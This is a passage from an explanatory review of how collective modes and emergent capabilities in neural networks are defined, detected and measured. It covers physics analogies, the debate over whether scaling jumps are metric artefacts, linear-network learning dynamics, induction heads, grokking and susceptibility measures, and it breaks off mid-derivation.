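# Collective modes and emergent capabilities in large neural networks: how they are identified and controlled

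## What are collective modes and emergent capabilities?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Through this training it develops abilities, such as translation and arithmetic, and dispositions, which are standing tendencies such as caution or flattery. Engineers do not add these one at a time, and they often cannot find a single part of the trained network that holds a given ability. Research on collective modes and emergent capabilities looks for what else in the network might account for it.

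A collective mode is a pattern across many parts of a network, or across many of its training examples, that can be described with one or a few numbers. An emergent capability, in the broadest sense, is an ability of the whole network that none of its parts has alone. If capabilities and dispositions take the form of modes, people can find, measure and perhaps adjust them without tracking billions of separate numbers. Otherwise, summary measurements will miss some of what the network can do.

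Both ideas come from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, but denied that knowing these laws is enough to work out how large aggregates behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. One of his examples was superconductivity, which physicists took some thirty years to explain after they had all the basic laws they needed.

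*Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) applied this idea to a network model of memory. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and memories are stored in the strengths of the connections between every pair of neurons. Neurons update at different moments, each switching on or off according to the weighted sum of the others, until the network settles. If the network starts from a large enough part of a memory, it settles into the whole memory, and the failure of single neurons makes little difference. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, gives the network's limit as about 0.14 memories per neuron; beyond it, the network produces states that match nothing it has stored. An observer can follow the recall of one memory with a single number that depends on all the neurons together.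 This number is each neuron's state multiplied by its value in the stored pattern, averaged over all neurons. A result of 1 means complete recall, and a result near 0 means an unrelated state.

### The parts of a network

A neuron in a modern network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, change with every word.

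Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, measures how badly the network predicted the next token (a word or a piece of one), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of the same procedure on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as polite answers to questions. A prompt changes only the activations, not the weights.

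Nearly all large language models are transformers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of these models, describes the architecture as a token embedding, then a stack of blocks, then an unembedding. The embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, and the unembedding turns the last list into scores for possible next tokens. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which is a bank of ordinary neurons. The attention layer consists of several attention heads. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and brings over a weighted mixture of information from the earlier tokens. The MLP layer works on each token separately.

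What ties the blocks together is the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it. Nothing overwrites the list, so its final value is a plain sum:

final residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

This sum is one reason a transformer can be described collectively. For example, forty heads may each add a little of the same pattern, so the total depends on all of them but only slightly on any one.

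### Directions, and how to look for them

The residual stream for one token might hold 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed list of the same length, usually scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 1. The dot product of an activation with a direction (multiply entry by entry, then add) measures how much of that direction the activation contains. In four dimensions, the dot product of the activation (2, 1, 0, 3) with the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 3. Because the residual stream is a sum, its dot product with any direction is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each component contributed, apart from the effect of a rescaling step that transformers apply before each layer and at the end.

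Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths, so it ignores their size. In the example, the activation has length √14, about 3.74, and the cosine is about 0.80. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. In 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two or three, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 in size. A cosine of 0.3 between two independently found directions may look small, but it is far larger than chance would produce.

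Principal component analysis finds directions without requiring anyone to specify in advance what they mean. It subtracts the average from a large collection of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. Singular value decomposition does the same for any table of numbers. If the rows are input texts and the columns are neurons, it rewrites the table as a sum of components, each a pattern over the texts multiplied by a pattern over the neurons and by a strength. If three components reproduce the table almost exactly, then three numbers per text capture nearly all the activity of thousands of neurons. However, neither method uses any information about the model's behaviour. The direction of greatest variation may reflect something unimportant, such as a word's position in its sentence,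 while a direction with little variation determines whether the model refuses a request.

Both methods also share a restriction: they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, all at right angles. Many researchers suspect that networks pack in more patterns than that, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for this case. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum over a dictionary of directions,

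activation ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the dictionary may hold tens of thousands of entries, called latents, but nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, … are zero for any one token. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate copy and penalises it for using many latents at once. People then name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. The name is their interpretation, and it can be wrong or too narrow even when the direction itself is useful.

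### Two masses and three springs

The word "mode" has an exact meaning in mechanics, and the simplest case shows what a collective description can do. Two equal masses m slide on a frictionless surface between two walls. One spring joins the left wall to the left mass, another joins the masses to each other, and a third joins the right mass to the right wall. All three have stiffness k. With x₁ and x₂ for the displacements from rest and two strokes for acceleration, the University of Texas' *Two Spring-Coupled Masses*, a page of lecture notes, starts from

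m x₁″ = −k x₁ + k (x₂ − x₁)

m x₂″ = −k (x₂ − x₁) − k x₂

Each equation contains both displacements, so nobody can solve for one mass while ignoring the other. Adding the equations, and then subtracting them, removes the difficulty:

(x₁ + x₂)″ = −(k/m) (x₁ + x₂)

(x₁ − x₂)″ = −(3k/m) (x₁ − x₂)

The sum and the difference of the two displacements each behave like a single mass on a spring. When the masses swing together, the middle spring keeps its length and only the wall springs act, so the squared frequency is k/m. When they swing against each other, the middle spring changes length by twice the displacement of either mass. This adds a force of 2k per unit of displacement to the wall spring's k, so the squared frequency is 3k/m. These two patterns are the normal modes, and any motion of the system is a mixture of them. If the left mass is pulled aside by a distance a while the right one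 is held at rest, and both are then released, the motion of each mass looks irregular, with swings that grow and fade, but the two modes oscillate evenly, each with amplitude a/2.

Each pattern is a property of the two masses together. If the right mass is clamped in place, the left mass oscillates with a squared frequency of 2k/m, which matches neither mode of the free system. Someone who studied the system only by immobilising one mass at a time would therefore measure a real frequency but never observe either mode. Researchers face the same difficulty whenever they study a network by switching off its parts.

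Two masses have two modes, and N masses on a line have N, so changing coordinates does not by itself make the description smaller. The description becomes smaller only if a few modes account for most of the motion, or for most of what the observer wants to know.

### From springs to networks

In a neural network, "mode" can refer to different kinds of patterns. A mode of the data is a pattern over training examples. For example, legal documents share a vocabulary and a tone, and one number per document measures how strongly it has them. A mode of the activations is a direction in activation space, and its amount changes from token to token as the model runs. A mode of the components is a group of heads or neurons that rise and fall together, or that respond together when something upstream changes. A mode of learning is a combination of weights that change together during training, so its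 amount varies over training steps instead of over inputs.

These patterns can line up, as they do in the singular value decomposition above, where every layer pairs a pattern over texts with a pattern over neurons, but they don't have to. A single attention head can write a direction in the residual stream that has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. Most directions have entries like this, whether they come from one head or MLP layer or from hundreds, so a pattern spread over coordinates may not be spread over the network's working parts. Whether a capability is collective therefore depends on what the claimed pattern is spread over.

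The comparison with springs is limited in two other ways. First, the spring equations above are linear, so their modes never affect one another. Neurons are nonlinear, so a pattern that behaves independently over one range of inputs may interfere with others outside it. Second, physicists derive the modes of springs from known forces, while researchers estimate those of a language model from a sample of activations, and a different sample or method can give different patterns.

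### What people mean by "emergent"

The vocabulary for capabilities is less settled than the vocabulary for collective modes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the older use of "emergence" in the study of complex systems from a newer, related use for language models. Four uses of the term matter here.

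In its most common sense, "emergence" refers to a jump in ability as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues applied "emergent" to abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite a typical example in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. When adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Other researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the way the test is scored.

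"Emergent" can also describe a sudden change during the training of a single fixed-size model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), a small transformer abruptly learns words of several characters, although its training updates are smooth and spread over the network.

Some writers call an ability "emergent" simply because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. They have applied the word to legal reasoning, analogies and internal "world models". The standard example of an emergent world model comes from OthelloGPT, a transformer that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello but formed an internal representation of the board.

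In complexity science, emergence means that a few large-scale variables are enough to predict what a system will do next. Once they are known, the small-scale details add almost nothing. An engineer can calculate the flow of water from its mass and pressure, for example, without knowing the position of every molecule. Krakauer and colleagues take this definition from the physics literature, where emergence does not have to be abrupt.

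The four uses are logically independent. A model could acquire an ability gradually yet organise it around two or three internal variables, or jump from failure to success with no simple organisation at all. McKenzie prefers a broader definition than any of the four, under which a property is emergent when the whole has it and the parts do not. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity, unpredictability or the other traits commonly linked with emergence are necessary or sufficient for it. Under his definition, almost everything a language model does is emergent, since a single neuron cannot translate or add, so the definition does not help identify which abilities have a compact internal description.

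Researchers can at least try to measure emergence in the complexity-science sense. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, did so in a small network. In it, 500 units with fixed random connections feed a "bottleneck" of ten numbers, which training adjusts so that a readout can predict the next step of a chaotic system. The first of their two measures, self-prediction, compares how well a three-number summary of the bottleneck predicts its own next state with how much the 500 units, taken individually, reveal about that state. The second uses many versions of the network with different settings of the fixed part, and measures how independent the learned representation is of those settings. It equals 1 when the representation carries no information about which settings were used. Independence rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the increase complete by about the eighth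 pass over the training data. Self-prediction first fell, then recovered, and reached half of its rise only at about the fortieth pass. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the prediction targets, the early changes still occurred, but self-prediction did not later recover.

So a compact description can become independent of the underlying machinery before it becomes good at predicting, and some of that independence appears even without a real task. This result needs some caution because the self-prediction measure stayed negative throughout, whereas a positive value would have been enough to establish emergence by the criterion used. Rajpal and Goodman expect negative values with 500 units, because the subtraction repeatedly counts information that many units share, and they interpret only the changes. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) lists several formal measures of emergence,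 including synergy, and notes that they are not equivalent and can rank the same system differently.

### The argument against sudden jumps as evidence

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve "emergence" in language models for cases in which successful performance goes together with new coarse variables inside the network. They hold that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions are met:

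1. Scaling: adding more of the same components produces a new internal organisation that permits a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation permits a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
4. Novel bases: the system acquires a new internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities.
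5. Generalisation: what the system acquired on one task serves it on different ones.

Even criticality, the condition closest to the popular idea of a jump, requires a new organisation as well as a sudden change. A sharp rise on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) shows only the sudden change, which Krakauer and colleagues argue is not enough for several reasons. It is unclear whether models have distinct phases, as water does with ice and liquid. In a physical transition the experimenter changes one variable, such as temperature, whereas "scale" refers to a large body of interdependent text and interdependent weights. Above all, a test score measures external behaviour. A computer program that fails until someone adds its last control loop also improves discontinuously, and nobody would call that improvement emergent. McKenzie, who is more accepting of the term, adds that physicists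 usually identify a new phase by an order parameter, a measurable quantity that marks the new order, and that strict discontinuities exist only in infinitely large systems.

This rests on a distinction between two routes to complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical elements interact to produce something complex. For example, quartz develops an electric charge under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, and nobody designed or selected the atoms for that purpose. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from a rich environment. Organisms, brains and economies absorb structure from it, and every component adapts individually. Language models are clearly of this type because they take in vast amounts of human text, so an impressive output may reflect how much structure the text already contained. For such systems, Krakauer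 and colleagues ask that an explanation cover both the local mechanism and the global property that arises from it.

The argument that abrupt behaviour alone does not show emergence is hard to reject, because the unfinished program's behaviour can change abruptly without any internal simplification. What does count as emergence is less settled. Krakauer and colleagues write that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, yet their own list of knowledge-in emergence includes the receptive fields of the visual system and content-addressable memory, which evolution or learning produced. So training alone cannot disqualify a property. The remaining requirement is a compact internal description that predicts behaviour. Whether a capability meets it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between capabilities.

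The evidence they review is mixed. They cite work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in which only an enormous causal graph seems able to describe a model's mechanisms faithfully, even in simple contexts. This counts against compact descriptions. However, they also cite an unpublished result by Guth and Ménard on image-processing networks, where the statistics of the weights change qualitatively at the model size where test error peaks before falling again. They accept this as an emergent capability because the improvement is accompanied by an internal reorganisation. They withhold judgement on OthelloGPT. A later study described its board representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that this representation causes the model's legal moves to be weak.

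### Three tests for a proposed mode

The doubts about OthelloGPT are of different kinds. The claim that a capability or disposition corresponds to a collective mode combines three claims, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The first step is detection, which requires the pattern to appear in data that wasn't used to find it. New data is needed because, with 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples, there is almost always a direction that separates any two groups of examples, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss. The new data should also differ in kind from the old. If every deceptive answer in the original sample was long, a supposed direction for deception may only measure length.

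In the prediction test, researchers check whether the amount of the mode predicts what the model will do. A network can carry information that it never uses, so a detectable pattern may have no bearing on the output. A fair test also includes simpler predictors, such as the wording of the prompt, and checks whether adding the mode improves the prediction.

Control is the most demanding requirement. Changing the mode must change the behaviour in the expected direction, by roughly the expected amount, and without much damage to everything else. A mode can predict a behaviour without controlling it, just as a thermometer's reading tracks the warmth of a room but heating the bulb does not warm the room. This test also requires a comparison with random directions, because a hard enough push along one can garble a model's text, leaving fewer lies but also fewer true statements.

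The masses on springs pass all three tests exactly. We can compute x₁ + x₂ from a film of the motion, use its frequency to predict every later swing, and excite that mode without exciting the other by pushing both masses equally. A direction in a language model can at best pass the tests approximately, so a result is useful only if it includes how well the direction did on each test, which inputs were used, and what it was compared with.

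## Do capabilities appear suddenly, and what changes inside the network when they do?

The jump in three-digit addition accuracy, from 1% to 8% to 80%, occurred across OpenAI's GPT-3 language models, which were published in 2020 and differ mainly in size. The overall performance of such models improves smoothly, but their individual abilities are harder to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as a seasonal average.

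*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. On a wider arithmetic test, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose at 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model, rose only at 68 billion. On a test of word meaning in context, the largest GPT-3 scored at chance, and the first model to do better was Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Wei and colleagues called this pattern a phase transition.

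### Does the scoring make the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the test. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent emergence, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

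Addition shows how this can happen, because a model gets credit only if every digit is right. Suppose that the answer has four digits and that errors in different digits are independent. The score is then the fourth power of the accuracy per digit:

0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01

0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08

0.945⁴ ≈ 0.80

Accuracies of 32%, 53% and 94.5% per digit would therefore produce roughly the scores of the models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Between the first two models, accuracy per digit rises by 21 points and the score by only 7. Between the second and third, which differ much more in size, accuracy per digit rises by about 42 points and the score by 72. The score would thus jump without a similar jump in the underlying skill. Even the smallest model would be well above the 10% accuracy per digit expected from guessing, and a test that scored each digit separately would have shown this early.

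These accuracies are calculated from the scores as if errors were independent, but real errors are not, since one missed carry can spoil several digits. Wei and colleagues had already found direct evidence of hidden progress by measuring cross-entropy loss on six tasks. This loss falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct text, and it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought the scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can multiply.

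A classification test can produce a jump in another way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows with the logarithm of model size and a benchmark that records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold, even though the score grows smoothly. On a multiple-choice question, a model crosses the threshold when it scores the correct option higher than every wrong one. The result of a whole test would jump this way only if models crossed the thresholds for most of its questions at about the same size.

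*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether scoring thresholds were responsible for sudden improvements on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures: the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three measures improved markedly only after the loss in pre-training, the main round of training on general text, had fallen below a certain value, so scoring thresholds cannot account for the pattern.

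The result also suggests that pre-training loss is a better basis for forecasting abilities. Loss falls fairly predictably as models grow, so a developer can often estimate when a planned model will reach a given loss. But the developer still needs to know the loss at which an ability appears, and small models that have not reached that loss do not show what it is.

Chance also makes forecasting harder. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random seeds, which set the starting point of training, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. The runs fell into two clusters even when scored on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, instead of on exact answers. Whether a model of a given size acquires the ability may thus depend on the seed, and a curve with one run per size can show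 a jump that is due only to luck. It makes more sense to forecast the probability that a run succeeds, which can rise gradually even if each run either succeeds or fails.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in capability but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during a single training run. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

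### Separate steps from smooth training

The whole course of learning can be calculated in one kind of network, the deep linear network. It has several layers but no nonlinear functions, so each layer only multiplies and adds, and the layers could be merged into one without changing what the network can compute. Learning is more complicated than in a single layer, because the best change to one layer depends on the current weights of the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers of weights.

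They start from a table of correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. For each mode the network has a weight u from the input pattern into the hidden layer and a weight v from there to the output pattern. The product a = uv is the amount of the mode that the network has learned. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

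T du/dt = v (s − a)

T dv/dt = u (s − a)

Time t counts passes through the data, and T is 1 divided by the learning rate. If u and v start out equal, these equations combine into one:

T da/dt = 2a (s − a)

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to a, which is tiny. It then accelerates, and stops as a approaches s. The solution, from a starting value a₀, is

a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = exp(2st/T)

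and the mode reaches half its strength at t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). From a₀ = 0.01, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 get there at about 0.75T, 1.32T and 2.30T.

How distinct these steps look depends on the starting weights. A mode takes about 2.2T/s to go from 10% to 90% of its strength, whatever the value of a₀. With a₀ = 0.01, the steps overlap because the second mode reaches 10% at 0.77T, before the first reaches 90% at 1.02T. With the starting value of 0.000001 that Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, the three modes reach half strength at about 1.90T, 3.63T and 6.91T. The total squared error stays near 21 (4² + 2² + 1²), then drops to about 5, to 1 and finally to 0, with flat stretches in between. These steps appear even though every weight changes smoothly and the scoring has no threshold.

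The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Simulated linear networks that started from small random weights learned the features of 32 items from a five-level family tree reasonably close to the way the solution predicts, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A nonlinear network also came reasonably close on the same task. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies the solution to data with such a tree structure and finds that the network separates broad categories before their subdivisions. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, notes that this order matches much of what psychologists have observed in how infants acquire concepts.

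The solution also covers jumps in capability as networks get larger. A linear network with N hidden units can hold at most N modes, and training settles on the N strongest. If the data contain modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, a network with two hidden units will never learn the weakest mode, however long it trains, but a network with three will learn it. This meets Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, and the only internal change is one additional mode.

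### Measurements inside networks

No such solution exists for transformers, so researchers record internal quantities during training and check whether they change when behaviour does. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the one before it.

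In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed transformers of many sizes through training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it used the preceding text. This advantage grew abruptly in a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. Models with only one layer, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change. Modifying the architecture to make the heads easier to form shifted the timing as expected. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads also removed most of the advantage, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational. A sudden gain in ability can therefore coincide with the formation of a few identifiable heads, and need not involve a pattern spread across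 the whole network.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found a comparable change in BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. At one point in training, its attention heads rapidly began to link grammatically related words. The jump remained when the study replaced a yes-or-no measure with the amount of attention on the correct word. Accuracy on most of the language tasks in the GLUE benchmark also rose sharply at this point.

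In other cases, performance jumps long after the internal change has begun. Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon fitted their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, they abruptly began to solve the new examples too, a pattern the researchers named "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as angles on a few circles, one per frequency, and combines the angles with trigonometric identities. Each frequency is a wave over all 113 possible inputs, so a handful of modes describes this capability almost completely. One of their progress measures is the loss when only these frequencies are kept, and another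 is the loss on the training examples when they are removed. By both measures, the mechanism had been forming gradually while accuracy on new examples was still flat. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Such measures could in principle give early warning of a jump, but Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished algorithm before they could define them.

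### A transition in a small transformer

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for a sudden change in ordinary text. Its model had eight layers and 3.6 million parameters, and learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Training ran from five random seeds for up to 600 epochs (passes through the data). At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters, and a word counted as correct if it occurred in the training text.

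The change came at around epochs 230 to 250, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. To test for hidden order, the study divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words and the incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each set of counts by its mean. This ratio is 1 for rare events that occur independently. It fell from near 1 to below 1 for correct words, and rose from below 1 to near 1 for incorrect words. A measure of how far the whole distribution of counts departed from that of rare independent events changed in the same period.

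The change in the ratios is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The ratio is then 1 − q for the number of correct words in a window and q for the number of incorrect words. As the model improves and q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A growing share of correct words is therefore enough to produce the reported reversal. The addition argument also applies, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters fit together. Every measure comes from generated text, so none shows what happened to the weights or activations. The study documents a fairly rapid change in output, but it does not establish the inferred internal reorganisation.

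### Summary variables for learning

The grokking measures work only for an algorithm that researchers already understand, so others have looked for variables they can compute for any network. One option is to track susceptibilities, which measure how components respond to small changes in the training data. In *Collective variables of neural networks*, Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024) use the neural tangent kernel instead. For each example, they calculate how much the output would change for a small change in each weight, which gives a list of numbers. The kernel is a table of the dot products between these lists. If the entry for two examples is large, a training step on one will also shift the network's answer to the other.

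From this table they take two numbers. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, indicates how far a typical training step moves the outputs. The entropy indicates in how many independent ways the outputs can move:

S = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, scaled so that they sum to 1. If four examples all have the same list, there is one non-zero eigenvalue and the entropy is 0. If their lists are equally long and at right angles, each eigenvalue is 1/4 and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

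On handwritten digits, entropy usually fell at the start of training. In small networks it stayed low, which Tovey and colleagues interpret as compression, with the network treating many examples alike. In larger networks it rose again, in a phase they call structure formation. A transformer that learned to label parts of speech in ancient Greek went straight into structure formation. In the most suggestive result, an agent learning the video game Pong showed a sharp rise in entropy and trace after roughly 1,000 episodes, in the episode just before it began to earn positive rewards.

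If this held more widely, it could provide a warning even when the algorithm is unknown, but so far it has been observed in only one transition in one game. For these larger models, Tovey and colleagues estimated the kernel from samples of only 20 data points. A rise in entropy also does not indicate which ability is about to appear.

Another approach is to describe the weights themselves with fewer numbers. Li and Huang (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical modes from deep learning*, write the table of weights between two layers as a sum of modes, each of which combines a pattern over the first layer, a pattern over the second and an importance score. They train these modes directly instead of the individual weights. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons did as well with 30 modes per layer as with ordinary training, using 35,910 adjustable numbers instead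 of 89,400. The number of modes needed grew only with the logarithm of the layer's width, and eventually stopped growing.

In a network with 70 modes per layer, fewer than 15% of the modes accounted for most of its accuracy on new images, and removing the weakest first did much less damage than removing modes at random. This is good evidence that a few modes are enough for this task. However, Li and Huang built the modes into the network from the start, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces the same ones. They also acknowledge that a table of weights can be split into modes in more than one way.

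In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive their variables from a symmetry. Swapping the units of a layer, such as its neurons or attention heads, doesn't change what the layer computes. Because of this symmetry, while the weights are still close to zero, the output of most common layers depends approximately on a single matrix, M = WWᵀ, where each column of W holds the weights of one unit. The size of M depends on the number of weights per unit, not the number of units. For a linear network with two layers, M contains the learned strengths a from above.

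Under certain conditions on the data, M splits into modes that obey the equations ecologists use for competing species, and the modes switch on one after another. When there are very many modes, the steps merge into a smooth curve, on which the loss falls as a power of training time. This could explain how the total loss can fall smoothly while particular skills appear abruptly. However, the theory covers only training time, not differences between small and large models. It is also of limited use for transformers, because at this level of approximation a full attention layer only averages over tokens. The matching that makes an induction head work appears only in the terms the approximation leaves out.

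### How far the term "phase transition" is earned

In physics, a phase transition requires an order parameter that changes as a control parameter passes a critical value, and the change must become sharper as the system grows. In a magnet, for instance, magnetisation disappears as temperature rises, and this happens over a narrower range of temperatures in a larger magnet.

Jumps between models of different sizes do not meet this standard. For the reasons Krakauer and colleagues give, a test score is a poor order parameter and "scale" is a poor control parameter. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Pre-training loss is a more plausible control parameter. Using it would also make the third requirement testable, because researchers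 could compare models of different sizes at the same loss and see whether the larger ones change more sharply.

Linear networks come closer to a phase transition. The order parameter is a, the control parameter is training time, and the change gets sharper as the starting weights get smaller. The number of neurons has no effect because it does not appear in the formula. For a mode of strength 1, the rise from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 96% as long as the time it takes to reach half strength when a₀ = 0.01, and 32% as long when a₀ = 0.000001. This ratio approaches zero only as the starting weights approach zero. Ziyin and colleagues liken this limit to the limit of infinite size in physics.

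Grokking has a theory that treats it more literally as a phase transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who analysed a two-layer network with two competing stable states, one that memorises and one that generalises. When the generalising state becomes the more stable, the order parameter jumps, as it does when water freezes. There is no comparable theory for the Shakespeare model. The study tested that model at only one size and left it to future work to check whether the change at epochs 230 to 250 becomes sharper in larger models. That check would distinguish a true critical point from a simple threshold.

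## Can modes be found by perturbing the data and watching the network respond?

Researchers can study a network after training, rather than during it, by disturbing it slightly, as physicists do with materials. In spectroscopy, a physicist shines light of many frequencies on a molecule and records how much of each it absorbs. The molecule absorbs strongly at frequencies that match its normal modes, so the peaks reveal its structure. Timaeus, a research organisation, applies this idea to language models, with the training data in place of light. Its researchers estimate how each part of a network would respond if one token became slightly more frequent in one context.

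### Modes of the data

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, define the patterns to which a network might respond. They start from a table of next-token probabilities, with a column for each context (the text so far) and a row for each possible next token. The modes again come from singular value decomposition, this time of the table, and each pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens.

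For example, suppose that two contexts both end in a full stop. A capitalised word usually follows context A, and a newline usually follows context B:

| Next token | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Newline | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This table has two modes. The uniform mode, with singular value 1, weights both contexts and both tokens equally and contributes 0.5 to every entry. The contrast mode, with singular value 0.8, gives opposite signs to A and B, and to capitals and newlines. It adds 0.4 to the two likely combinations and subtracts 0.4 from the unlikely ones, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. A third context, in which each continuation has probability 0.5, has no component along the contrast mode because the two equal probabilities cancel. Chen and Murfet also weight contexts by frequency, but if A and B are equally common, this only rescales both singular values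 by the same factor.

In real text, they found modes that involve punctuation, infinitives and newlines. These modes are properties of the text, and a network may not have learned anything that corresponds to them.

### Measuring a response

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure of the network's response. They call it susceptibility, after the physical quantity for how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field. For one component, usually an attention head, and one example, made up of a context and its next token, it is

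χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a setting of the weights close to the trained ones, L(w) is the average loss over all text, and ℓ(w) is the loss on the example, so ℓ(w) − L(w) is the example's excess loss. The component's observable, φ(w), is the rise in average loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. The covariance measures how much the excess loss and φ(w) rise and fall together over many values of w.

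The formula contains no change to the data, although susceptibility is defined as the response to one. To see why, imagine a cloud of possible weight settings in which those with lower loss are more probable:

probability of w ∝ exp(−nβ L(w))

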